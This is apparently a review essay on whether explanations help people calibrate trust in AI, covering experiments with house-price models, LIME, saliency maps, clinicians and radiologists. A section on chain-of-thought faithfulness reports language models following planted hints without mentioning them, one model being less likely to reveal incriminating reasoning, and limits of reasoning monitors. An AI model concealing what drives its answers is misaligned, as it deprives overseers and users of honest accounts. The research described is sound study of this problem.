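The researchers also tested whether people could catch a serious mistake. They made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model predicted far too high a price because it added $350,000 for each extra bathroom. People who saw the formula stayed closer to this prediction than people who did not. The imaginary apartment had no sale price to check estimates against, but the researchers also used a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and people who saw the formula made worse estimates of its price. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down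 to typical American levels, gave much the same results.

The third experiment had a different outcome. This time 1,000 people estimated the prices of all the apartments before they knew that there would be a model, and revised their estimates afterwards. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could then calculate the "weight of advice",

|*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|,

where *u*₁ is the first estimate, *m* the model's prediction and *u*₂ the final estimate. Someone who first says $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. People gave the clear two-feature model no more weight than the opaque eight-feature one. But those who saw a formula were now just as good as the others at correcting the large mistakes.

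The researchers suspected that people who had already looked at an apartment for themselves were more likely to notice its odd layout. They tested this in the fourth experiment with another 800 people. When there was no warning about the layout, people who saw the formula again corrected the model's mistakes less than people who didn't see it. When a red message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

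### Reasons for a single answer

Unlike a formula, which describes a whole model, a post-hoc explanation usually accounts for one output. Bansal and colleagues tested such explanations with 1,626 people. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and others answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people (84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions), so blindly following it would not give anyone a large advantage.

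Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this might be highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI, found with LIME. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument for the AI's answer. The researchers wrote these themselves with the help of a preparation book, since no automatic method at the time could produce reasonable ones.

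On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when highlighted words also explained the answer. The explanation didn't help on average because it tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Explanations had the same two effects on the logic questions. On the book reviews, people who saw the explanation were about five percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's errors there were obvious to people, and the researchers think participants may have learned from them to rely on the AI less.

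The conditions were quite favourable for learning when to trust the AI. Participants found out after each question whether they had been right, and those judging reviews could earn a bonus that they would not have won by accepting every AI answer. Bansal and colleagues also tried presenting the case for a second answer whenever the AI was less confident. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

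Clinicians might do better, since they know their subject and have more reason to care about errors. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in a trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. The clinicians reviewed the cases of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, test results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition) was a cause.

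The clinicians diagnosed two patients without AI and then six with an AI's predictions. The researchers used a reasonably accurate model for three of the six and a deliberately biased one for the other three. One biased model, for example, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia in any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that these explanations pointed to irrelevant features when the model was biased, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

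Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. The heatmaps may therefore have reduced the harm by about two points, but chance could easily have produced that difference (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points more harm to 7.2 points less). A modest benefit remains possible, but it is very unlikely that the heatmaps eliminated the loss in accuracy.

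The trained clinicians who saw no heatmaps also provide evidence about Kim's claim. Their accuracy fell by 11 points, which would not have happened if they had ignored the AI, so they relied on a system that gave them no reasons. They were judging written cases, with no patient at risk, and reliance is not quite the same as trust. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts will use only a system that is transparent to them.

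### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) varied when and how people saw an AI's advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that tasted similar but had less. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them by stating how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. The researchers made the AI miss the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals.

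Some people saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think, called "cognitive forcing functions". They had to click a button to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

| Correct choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Explained advice at once | Explained advice with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
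| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice and explanation immediately almost never found the right ingredient, while about half of the people without AI did. With the forcing functions, people found it more often, but still less often than people without AI. The forcing functions also reduced how often people adopted the AI's wrong choice, from 64% to 48%.

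The experiment shows that explanations failed to protect people from bad advice. It cannot show that explanations made the problem worse, because it did not include AI advice without an explanation. Bansal and colleagues provide better evidence on that question because they compared explained answers with unexplained ones.

The forcing functions did not improve overall accuracy either. If people did better when the AI was wrong and about the same overall, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. A rough calculation from the averages puts their accuracy at about 67% on the meals the AI got right, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice at once. Making people think is therefore most attractive where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a correct one.

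People also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who trusted the AI more and liked the system better tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A company that chose the interface its customers said they trusted most might well pick the one that led to more errors. People who enjoy mental effort improved more with the forcing designs on the full task of choosing both the ingredient and its replacement, while the improvement among others was small enough to be due to chance.

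### The results of many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured performance differences in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. People with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

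The analysis is consistent with the more detailed experiments, but it does not show that explanations have no effect on people. It compared experiments that differed in many other ways, and their results varied enormously. The average effect would also be near zero if explanations helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong.

People's own skill mattered much more. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding people made its results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study that used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The researchers suggest that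 people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer over the AI's. If they are right, how well people calibrate their trust may depend more on what they know about the subject than on what they know about the system.

Most of this evidence comes from systems that choose among fixed options, but people now often use language models, which can write a fluent argument for whatever answer they give. Newer experiments with such models do not always isolate the effect of the argument. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study, physicians talked to virtual patients played by the language model GPT-4o, with or without a live AI assistant. The researchers expected the assistant to make diagnoses more accurate, but also to lead physicians to submit more of the assistant's wrong diagnoses. Because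 the study compares having the assistant with not having it, it can measure overreliance on the assistant's suggestions but cannot separate the effect of a suggestion from the effect of the reasons offered for it.

Of the older tests, the logic questions used by Bansal and colleagues are the closest to reading a language model's explanation, because participants read a plausible written argument even when the answer was wrong. They did worse on those questions than people who saw only the answer and the AI's confidence. A language model's arguments could well have a similar effect, though users can also ask it further questions, which the participants could not do. Its argument also may not accurately describe how it reached the answer.

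### Why people accept explained errors

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and more than one may apply. Buçinca and colleagues think that people rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, treating the presence of an explanation as a sign of it. This fits the finding that people who reported more trust followed more of the AI's wrong choices of ingredient, but not significantly more of its right ones. It also fits a result from Bansal and colleagues, who replaced the AI's highlights on the reviews with better ones chosen by a person. More participants called those explanations useful, but the participants' accuracy did not improve.

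Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that seeing the formula put people at a disadvantage because it overloaded them with information. A person busy with a formula may not notice that an apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom. The experiment with the warning message supports this explanation, since drawing attention to the layout removed the disadvantage. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula, which gave them the most to read, also made the worst estimates. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence.

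Overload cannot be the only cause, because some explanations give people less to read. Several participants told Bansal and colleagues that they used the highlighted words to skim the reviews. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, and only the praise is highlighted, a reader may stop before reaching the complaint. The highlighting saves time by directing readers to the evidence for the AI's answer, but that evidence does little to help them notice when the answer is wrong.

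Checking the AI's answers also takes effort, and some participants may not have thought it worthwhile. Those who judged reviews earned five cents for each correct answer, and the AI was wrong 16% of the time. Leaving aside the bonus for a high total score, a perfect check was worth 0.8 cents on average to someone who would otherwise have accepted the AI's answer. A doctor has far more to lose from an error, but she also has less time for each case and may find the explanation harder to assess.

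Participants' written comments afterwards give some support to this idea. Among those who mentioned using the explanations, 17% of people working on the reviews said they used them to check the AI's reasoning, compared with 2% of people working on the logic questions. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because an argument about logic takes more work to check than a highlighted phrase. However, only 17 people described checking this way, and the tasks differed in other respects.

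### When an explanation helps

If the effort of checking matters, explanations should improve calibration when they make it much easier to see that an answer is wrong than to work out the right one. None of these experiments varied that effort while holding everything else constant, so the evidence is indirect, but the idea accounts for some otherwise puzzling differences.

Bansal and colleagues count the model that linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia as a success for explanation, because medical experts could recognise the error from the model's own terms. The clinicians in Jabbour's trial had a harder job because they had to notice that the heatmap marked bone, work out that the model might be using bone density as a sign of age, and conclude that its diagnosis had little to do with the patient's lungs. Jabbour said a clinician has to understand both what the explanation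 is communicating and "the explanation itself".

The red warning about bedrooms and bathrooms pointed people to a fact they could check in a second or two, though it revealed nothing about how the model worked. The warning was more useful for catching the mistake than the complete formula, because with the formula people would have had to work out for themselves that the model gave too much weight to bathrooms.

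An explanation that makes errors easy to find still doesn't help people who don't check it. In the experiment with meals, the explanation included a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. Whenever the AI was wrong, the ingredient with the most carbohydrate was missing from the list, so people could have found the error by comparing the list with the photograph. When people saw the AI's advice from the start, hardly any of them chose the missing ingredient. More chose it when the design made them stop and think, but still far fewer than among people who had only the photograph.

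## Can the explanation itself be trusted?

A post-hoc explanation is the output of a procedure, and a doctor who reads one usually can't check it against what the system computed. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) raises the problem that people use explanations to decide whether to trust a system, though it is not obvious that the explanations deserve trust either. A doctor who accepts a diagnosis because of the reasons given for it is relying on the method that produced those reasons as well as on the system.

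Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches how the system actually reached its output. Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just from how sensible it looks.

### How LIME can misstate the reasons

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method designed to explain any classifier using only its inputs and outputs. LIME explains a single case in five steps.

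1. Describe the case by parts that a person can understand, such as symptoms, words or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies of the case by removing some of these parts at random.
3. Run the system on each copy and record the output.
4. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a simple model to the outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few parts, and show the weights to the user.

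In the last step, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²,

where *f*(*z*) is the system's output for an altered copy *z*, *g*(*z*) is the simple model's output and π(*z*) is the weight for closeness. A low total means that *g* imitates the system well around this case. It does not mean that *g* reaches its outputs in the same way.

Suppose a system gives a 90% probability of flu to anyone who has both a headache and a sneeze, and 10% to everyone else. LIME explains its output for a patient with both symptoms by removing one or both and fitting a sum to the system's outputs. If all four versions had equal weight, the best-fitting sum would start at −10% and add 40 percentage points for each symptom. This gives 70% with both symptoms, 30% with one and −10% with neither, so the sum and the system are always on the same side of 50%. But a doctor would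 conclude from the sum that sneezing alone makes flu more likely, when in this system it makes no difference.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the system behaves in a complicated way even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits and telling the user. That would help here, since the sum is off by 20 points in all four versions. It helps less when the real reason is not among the parts LIME can use in its explanation. Their example is a model that labels any sepia-toned photograph "retro". LIME can only list patches of the picture, so it cannot give the sepia tone as the reason.

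LIME also draws its altered copies at random, so the same case can get different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this randomness, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* warns against overlooking the uncertainty.

LIME can still be very good at finding faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on test data. The explanation listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Anyone can check this explanation by counting the words in the data, so nobody has to take it on trust.

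An explanation that reveals no fault is much harder to check. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a classifier could decide purely by race and still receive innocuous explanations from LIME and SHAP, two popular methods. Both methods build explanations from a system's outputs on artificial cases, which may not reflect how it treats real people. The demonstration assumes an owner who intends to deceive, so it gives little evidence of how often explanations mislead when the owner is honest. Still, a regulator should not accept an innocuous explanation as proof of fairness. Comparing the classifier's real decisions across racial groups would have exposed the bias without any explanation.

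### Heatmaps that hardly depend on the system

For images, the usual explanation is a heatmap, also called a saliency map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several ways of making these maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

In one test, the researchers replaced a trained network's settings with random numbers and compared the maps before and after. A random network has learned nothing, so a map of what the trained network had learned should change a great deal. In the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network to memorise the wrong labels. They point out that if diagnoses were assigned to CT scans at random and the map stayed the same, the map could not have explained how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

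Two methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed these tests. Guided backpropagation and a variant of it failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. With two other methods, the numbers behind the map changed considerably, but a person could still make out the shape of the photographed bird in the map. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the network. Such maps may be convincing because people expect a network to use the bird's outline.

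A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that the results depend on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. So a method that fails on one task may be informative on another. A map can also pass because it changes with the network, yet still describe the network poorly.

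Even an accurate saliency map shows only which parts of an image a network uses. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) shows two such maps for a photograph of a dog. The map of the evidence for a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map of the evidence for a transverse flute.

In medicine, Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that heatmaps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on chest X-rays. The heatmaps may have misrepresented what the network used, or the network may have used the wrong part of the image. Either way, a doctor can't rely on the heatmaps to find the disease. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still describes explanation methods as unstable, limited in fidelity and insufficiently validated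 in clinics.

### Language models that state their own reasons

Large language models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike a LIME explanation, which comes after the output, a chain of thought can affect the output. Many researchers treat it as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought present them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

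Nobody can directly observe a model's true reasons, so researchers introduce a possible influence and test whether the model reports it. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If the model switches to A when given the hint, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

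Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023, using suggested answers and patterns in the example questions. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that these changed the models' answers without appearing in the stated reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested newer models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it.

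Young then gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models that anyone can download. When a hint influenced an answer, the reasoning acknowledged it 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who reads only the answer would miss most of them.

The newest models are harder to assess. Anthropic had said that its recent models hardly used such hints, which would make the test uninformative. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a study from Redwood Research, tested 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and found that all still followed some misleading hints. The GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned the hints they followed, but outsiders see only a summary of these newer models' reasoning, which may have left the hint out. OpenAI's *Safety overview*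 (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

The exact percentages deserve little weight, because they depend on who or what decides whether a text acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The Redwood study could not reproduce Anthropic's results for DeepSeek-R1. It got a similar rate of acknowledgement when an older Claude model judged the texts, and a much higher rate when a newer one did.

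It is also unclear what it means when an explanation omits an influence. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) found that 11 models mentioned hints in 20.7% of trials, a figure that includes trials in which the hint had no effect. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, the models nearly always said yes. These answers do not justify Mehta's conclusion that the models see the influence and choose not to report it, because the hint was still in the conversation and the question prompted them to look for it. When Mehta instructed some of the models to report any hints, they also reported hints in 68.2% of the questions that contained none.

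Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that omits a hint can be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They had small models answer the same questions many times. With the professor's hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. With hints hidden in the formatting, extra attempts made little difference. They also found that a hint could influence the answer through the reasoning even when the reasoning didn't mention it.

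The distinction is fair, but a user normally sees one explanation, not 16. If each attempt had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

A user who saw a single attempt would miss the hint 87% of the time, whether we call the explanation unfaithful or incomplete.

Stated reasoning is probably more informative when a model needs it to work out the answer. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports that 11 models often followed simple hints without saying so, but rarely followed hints that took some computation to use. Multiple-choice questions with planted answers may therefore make stated reasoning look worse than it is on harder problems. But stated reasoning can also be unreliable without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that, on ordinary questions,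 models sometimes gave the same answer to two contradictory questions, with different reasoning for each.

A text can also be useful without being a full account of the computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) planted hints from an authority in factual questions. An automatic monitor correctly separated changed answers from unchanged ones, although seven analyses of the models' internal workings could not isolate a compact mechanism. In their study of software vulnerabilities, the researchers did find evidence of what was influencing the models internally, but the monitor did no better than always guessing the more common category, even when it was given the correct answer.

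### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin recommends using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. An interpretable model supplies its own explanation, so nobody has to check whether a separate one is faithful to the model.

Rudin argues that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a person who can't tell which cases those are has reason to doubt the explanation in every case.

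Even an explanation that matches a model's outputs can be wrong about how the model produced them. In the crime data Rudin has worked with, race is correlated with age and criminal history. An explanation based on race could therefore reproduce most predictions of a model that uses only age and criminal history. A defendant given this explanation would be wrongly told that the model predicted his arrest because he is black.

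"Must be wrong" is slightly too strong, because an explanation can leave things out without being false. "With $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified for the loan" can be true of an opaque system, and anyone with access can check it by running the system again. Rudin thinks such statements aren't enough for high-stakes decisions. They don't show a judge or a doctor how to combine the system's output with facts the system leaves out, and the smallest change that would alter the decision may differ from person to person.

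Rudin's other main claim is that interpretable models are often as accurate as black boxes. This applies mostly to tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age or income. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results let the team correct the data, which improved the predictions far more. In a 2018 contest to predict credit defaults, the organisers asked for a black box with an explanation, but an interpretable entry performed as well and won a prize. Rudin also cites a three-rule model that predicts new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary program used in American courts.

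Such simple models can be hard to find. One approach is to have a computer search for the set of rules that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The search can take a lot of computation and expert time, but Rudin thinks this is better than making a flawed decision.

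### Many models, one dataset

Why should an accurate simple model exist at all? Rudin's answer is that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well. The *Rashomon set* is the set of all models whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

{*f* : error(*f*) ≤ lowest error + ε},

where ε is a small margin. Suppose one model is right about 850 of 1,000 test patients and another about 845. Chance could easily produce a difference of five patients, so the data give little reason to prefer the first model, even if the second is far simpler.

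Rudin suspects that these sets are often large, because very different algorithms tend to perform similarly on the same data. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to contain a model that people can follow. This is a good reason to look for one, though it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

The same idea applies to interpretable models. If two models are equally accurate but use different features, a doctor can understand exactly how either one makes its predictions and still not know which features cause the disease.

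### Images and text

The argument is weaker for images. Unlike a column in a patient's record, a single pixel in a mammogram has no meaning on its own, so a short rule about pixels would be useless. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (*Science*, 2021) suggests that many authorised medical devices use opaque models because people think they perform better on images and genetic data. But it warns against requiring post-hoc explanations.

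In reply, Rudin points to networks that classify an image by comparing its parts to parts of training images. Such a network might identify a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of sparrows in its training images. The network computes its classification from these comparisons, and such networks have been about as accurate as the opaque networks they were adapted from. But the network learns its own measure of similarity, so a person can see which parts it matched but not why it counted them as similar. That may be enough for identifying birds, but a radiologist using Allix5, the mammogram program, would learn little from seeing one normal-looking patch matched with another.

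For open-ended text, no interpretable model comes close to what large language models can do, so Rudin's advice is most useful where someone can build an interpretable alternative, as in credit scoring. One of Rudin's proposals fits this limit well, since the law would forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions only when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker version would make companies report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so that people could at least measure how much accuracy is lost by using them instead of assuming it.

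### Explanation or validation in health care

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, have similar doubts about explanations but propose a different remedy. They argue that current methods are unlikely to earn clinicians' trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias in decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous testing instead, both on patients from the same source as the training data (internal validation) and on patients from elsewhere (external validation). They also caution against requiring explainability for clinical use.

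Their focus on individual patients is important because a doctor has one explanation for the patient in front of her and no easy way to tell if it is a bad one. An engineer looking for faults in a model can tolerate many bad explanations, because she can check thousands of them for a suspicious pattern and then test that pattern by other means. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends explanations against critics who doubt their reliability, and its defence looks strongest for this kind of fault-finding.

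Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that used the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of X-ray machine, not the state of the patient's lungs. Validation at a hospital with different machines might have revealed a drop in accuracy. A heatmap over the word would have shown the engineers where to look for the cause.

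## How do professionals decide whether to rely on an opaque system?

Experts at work usually have more information than a system's output and an explanation of it. They can look at other tests, ask a colleague or remember how the system did last week. They also have little time, and their decisions affect a real patient or client. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, describe in unusual detail what experts do in this position. From January 2019, they spent ten months observing 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital as they made more than 1,000 diagnoses.

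### Three departments and their tools

Each department had an AI tool that used neural networks and gave no reasons for its outputs. Published studies reported that all three tools performed about as well as radiologists. The radiologists looked at the tool's output only after forming their own judgement.

| Department | Radiologist's task | Tool's output | Usual response to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
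| Chest | Find nodules, small spots in the lung that may be cancer, on a CT scan | A circle around each suspected nodule | Examined the spot, then accepted or rejected the mark |
| Breast | Find abnormal areas on a mammogram and judge whether they are malignant | Shapes around suspected cancers | Took a quick look and dismissed the mark |
| Children's | Estimate the maturity of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand | A bone age in years and months, labelled normal or abnormal | Looked at the X-ray again and kept the original estimate |

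In all three departments, the tool's result differed from the radiologist's judgment in most of the cases the researchers observed. The radiologists found this frustrating because they could not tell how the tool had reached its result. Two of the pediatric radiologists wondered whether their tool was using the wrist bones, which they would have considered a mistake, but they had no way to find out.

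When chest radiologists disagreed with the AI tool, they went back to the scan. A CT scan is a stack of thin cross-sections, so they could zoom in on the marked spot, scroll through the tissue around it, change the contrast and compare it with the patient's earlier scans. The tool marked three spots that one radiologist had passed over. He examined them, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another recognised two marked spots as pieces of bone that can look like nodules. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation", although the radiologists were examining the scan rather than the tool. They could find out what was at a marked spot, but they never learned why the tool had marked it.

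Breast radiologists each saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. Their tool often marked tissue they had already judged harmless. If every patient had one such mark and a proper check took a minute, the checks would add more than an hour and a half to the day, so the radiologists dismissed the marks. The absence of a mark didn't help them much either. One explained that if an area looked worrying, they could not cancel the biopsy just because the tool had not marked it. As a result, the tool had almost no influence on their decisions.

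The children's radiologists had only one X-ray and a textbook of standard images, one for each year of age. In one case, a radiologist put a boy's bone age between 8 and 9, and the tool put it close to 10. She checked the X-ray and textbook again, saw nothing new and kept her estimate. The tool also gave ages to the month, such as 11 years 8 months. The textbook didn't, and the radiologists didn't know how they would defend such a precise figure if asked.

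### Why only one department used its tool's advice

The three tools were about equally opaque, so opacity cannot explain the difference between the departments. The tools' published accuracy and the radiologists' attitudes to AI were also similar. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three other things mattered: whether the tool made radiologists more certain, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could examine. This is plausible, but three departments are too few to show which mattered most.

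Experience with a tool probably also affected whether professionals relied on it. Chest radiologists had seen their tool catch nodules they had missed. When it failed to load one afternoon, a radiologist messaged the technician, then telephoned, and only reluctantly finished her report without it. She said that "every now and then it picks up something real".

The researchers did not have the patients' long-term outcomes, so they could not tell which department's trust was better calibrated. Chest radiologists felt more certain after checking the tool's marks, but they may not have been right more often. Breast radiologists may have been right to ignore a tool that raised so many alarms, but they may also have missed some benefit by doing so. In one case, a radiologist recalled a patient because of an area the tool had not marked, and a colleague judged the area benign on the new images.

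All the radiologists opened the tool's results, so a record of clicks would have shown that all three departments had adopted it successfully. A leader of AI research at the hospital thought that people would accept a tool without explanations if they could see that it performed well. This poorly predicted how the experts in two of the three departments behaved. Whether the published figures should have persuaded the radiologists depends on how good those figures were.

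### When experts doubt the right answers

In a companion study at the same hospital, *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) followed 23 managers, mostly practising radiologists, as they considered five AI tools. The managers began with each tool's AUC, a standard measure of accuracy. For a tool that separates diseased from healthy cases, the AUC is the probability that it gives a random diseased case a higher score than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. One mammogram tool had a reported AUC of 0.93, 0.11 higher than the radiologists', and a bone-age tool had a reported AUC of 0.989.

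The managers then tried the tools on the hospital's own cases, and all five disappointed them. A tool for outlining brain tumours included part of the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. Looking for reasons, the managers found that the experts who had read mammograms for the breast tool's evaluation had not seen the patients' earlier images. The developers had wanted a fair comparison with the software, but a radiologist who ignored earlier images in practice would be committing malpractice.

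They had a deeper doubt about the "ground truth", the labels that developers treat as the right answers when they train and test a tool. For the bone-age tool, the ground truth was the average of three radiologists' estimates. No later test can reveal a child's true bone age, and radiologists often disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier readings. One manager admitted she had no idea how good she and her colleagues were at the task.

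A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a tool gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question with probability *a*, the label is right with probability *b*, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree in a share of cases equal to

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

If the labels used to test a tool are right 85% of the time, the test will rank a perfect tool below one that has learned to repeat every mistake the labellers make. The perfect tool will score only 85%, while the other will score 100% despite being right 85% of the time.

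The same doubt applies to the hospital's own trials, which mostly compared the tools with the judgement of one or two local radiologists. The poor results could partly reflect different habits at different hospitals. The mammogram tool's developers had better labels because they used biopsy results, which are much stronger evidence than a radiologist's opinion.

The managers never settled how accurate the tools were, but they went ahead with three of them after considering how much harm an error would do and how good the existing method was. One tool moved urgent chest X-rays up the queue, so a false alarm would do little harm as long as the tool did not miss urgent patients. They went ahead with the tumour tool because one manager thought the current way of measuring tumours was so bad that almost anything would improve on it. The future of the two breast cancer tools was less clear.

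### What clinicians say they need

Interviews also suggest that experts want to check a system more than they want to understand it. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten intensive-care and emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. They asked the intensive-care clinicians to imagine an alarm warning of an imminent cardiac arrest that the clinicians had not suspected. Clinicians wanted to know which measurements had led to such a prediction, so that they could compare it with their own judgement and justify their decision to patients and colleagues. They also wanted to know how certain the prediction was.

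The clinicians were less interested in seeing similar past patients, which is close to the kind of explanation Kim built her model around. Some thought it could help with a difficult diagnosis, but they did not want it in an emergency. The clinicians could accept a model that sometimes performed poorly if they knew why. Published accuracy would matter when they first adopted a tool, but they would keep using it only if it was repeatedly right about their own patients.

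This last criterion is sensible but hard to apply to rare events. A doctor who sees three cardiac arrests a year will need a long time to tell a good alarm from a mediocre one, and false alarms may discourage her from relying on either long before that.

*Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health* (Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues, 2023) analysed interviews with 14 physicians, six nurse coordinators and 18 patients. The interviews were about a planned program to predict how long someone with advanced heart failure would survive after receiving a mechanical heart pump. Physicians and patients both cared most about accuracy, but the physicians disagreed about how much was enough. Some asked for about 70% and others for 90% or more.

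After accuracy, physicians asked about the data. They wanted to know whether it came from the pump model they now used and from hospitals with similar patient care. One pointed out that everyone in the main database had received a pump, so a model trained on it could not predict what would happen to a patient without one. Nobody said they needed to follow the calculations. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues therefore separate "source" explainability, which concerns the data behind a model, from "functional" explainability, which concerns how the model processes that data.

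Knowing the source helps a doctor judge whether a good test result applies to a patient, although it does not explain why that patient received a particular score. It therefore makes reliability evidence more useful but does not replace it.

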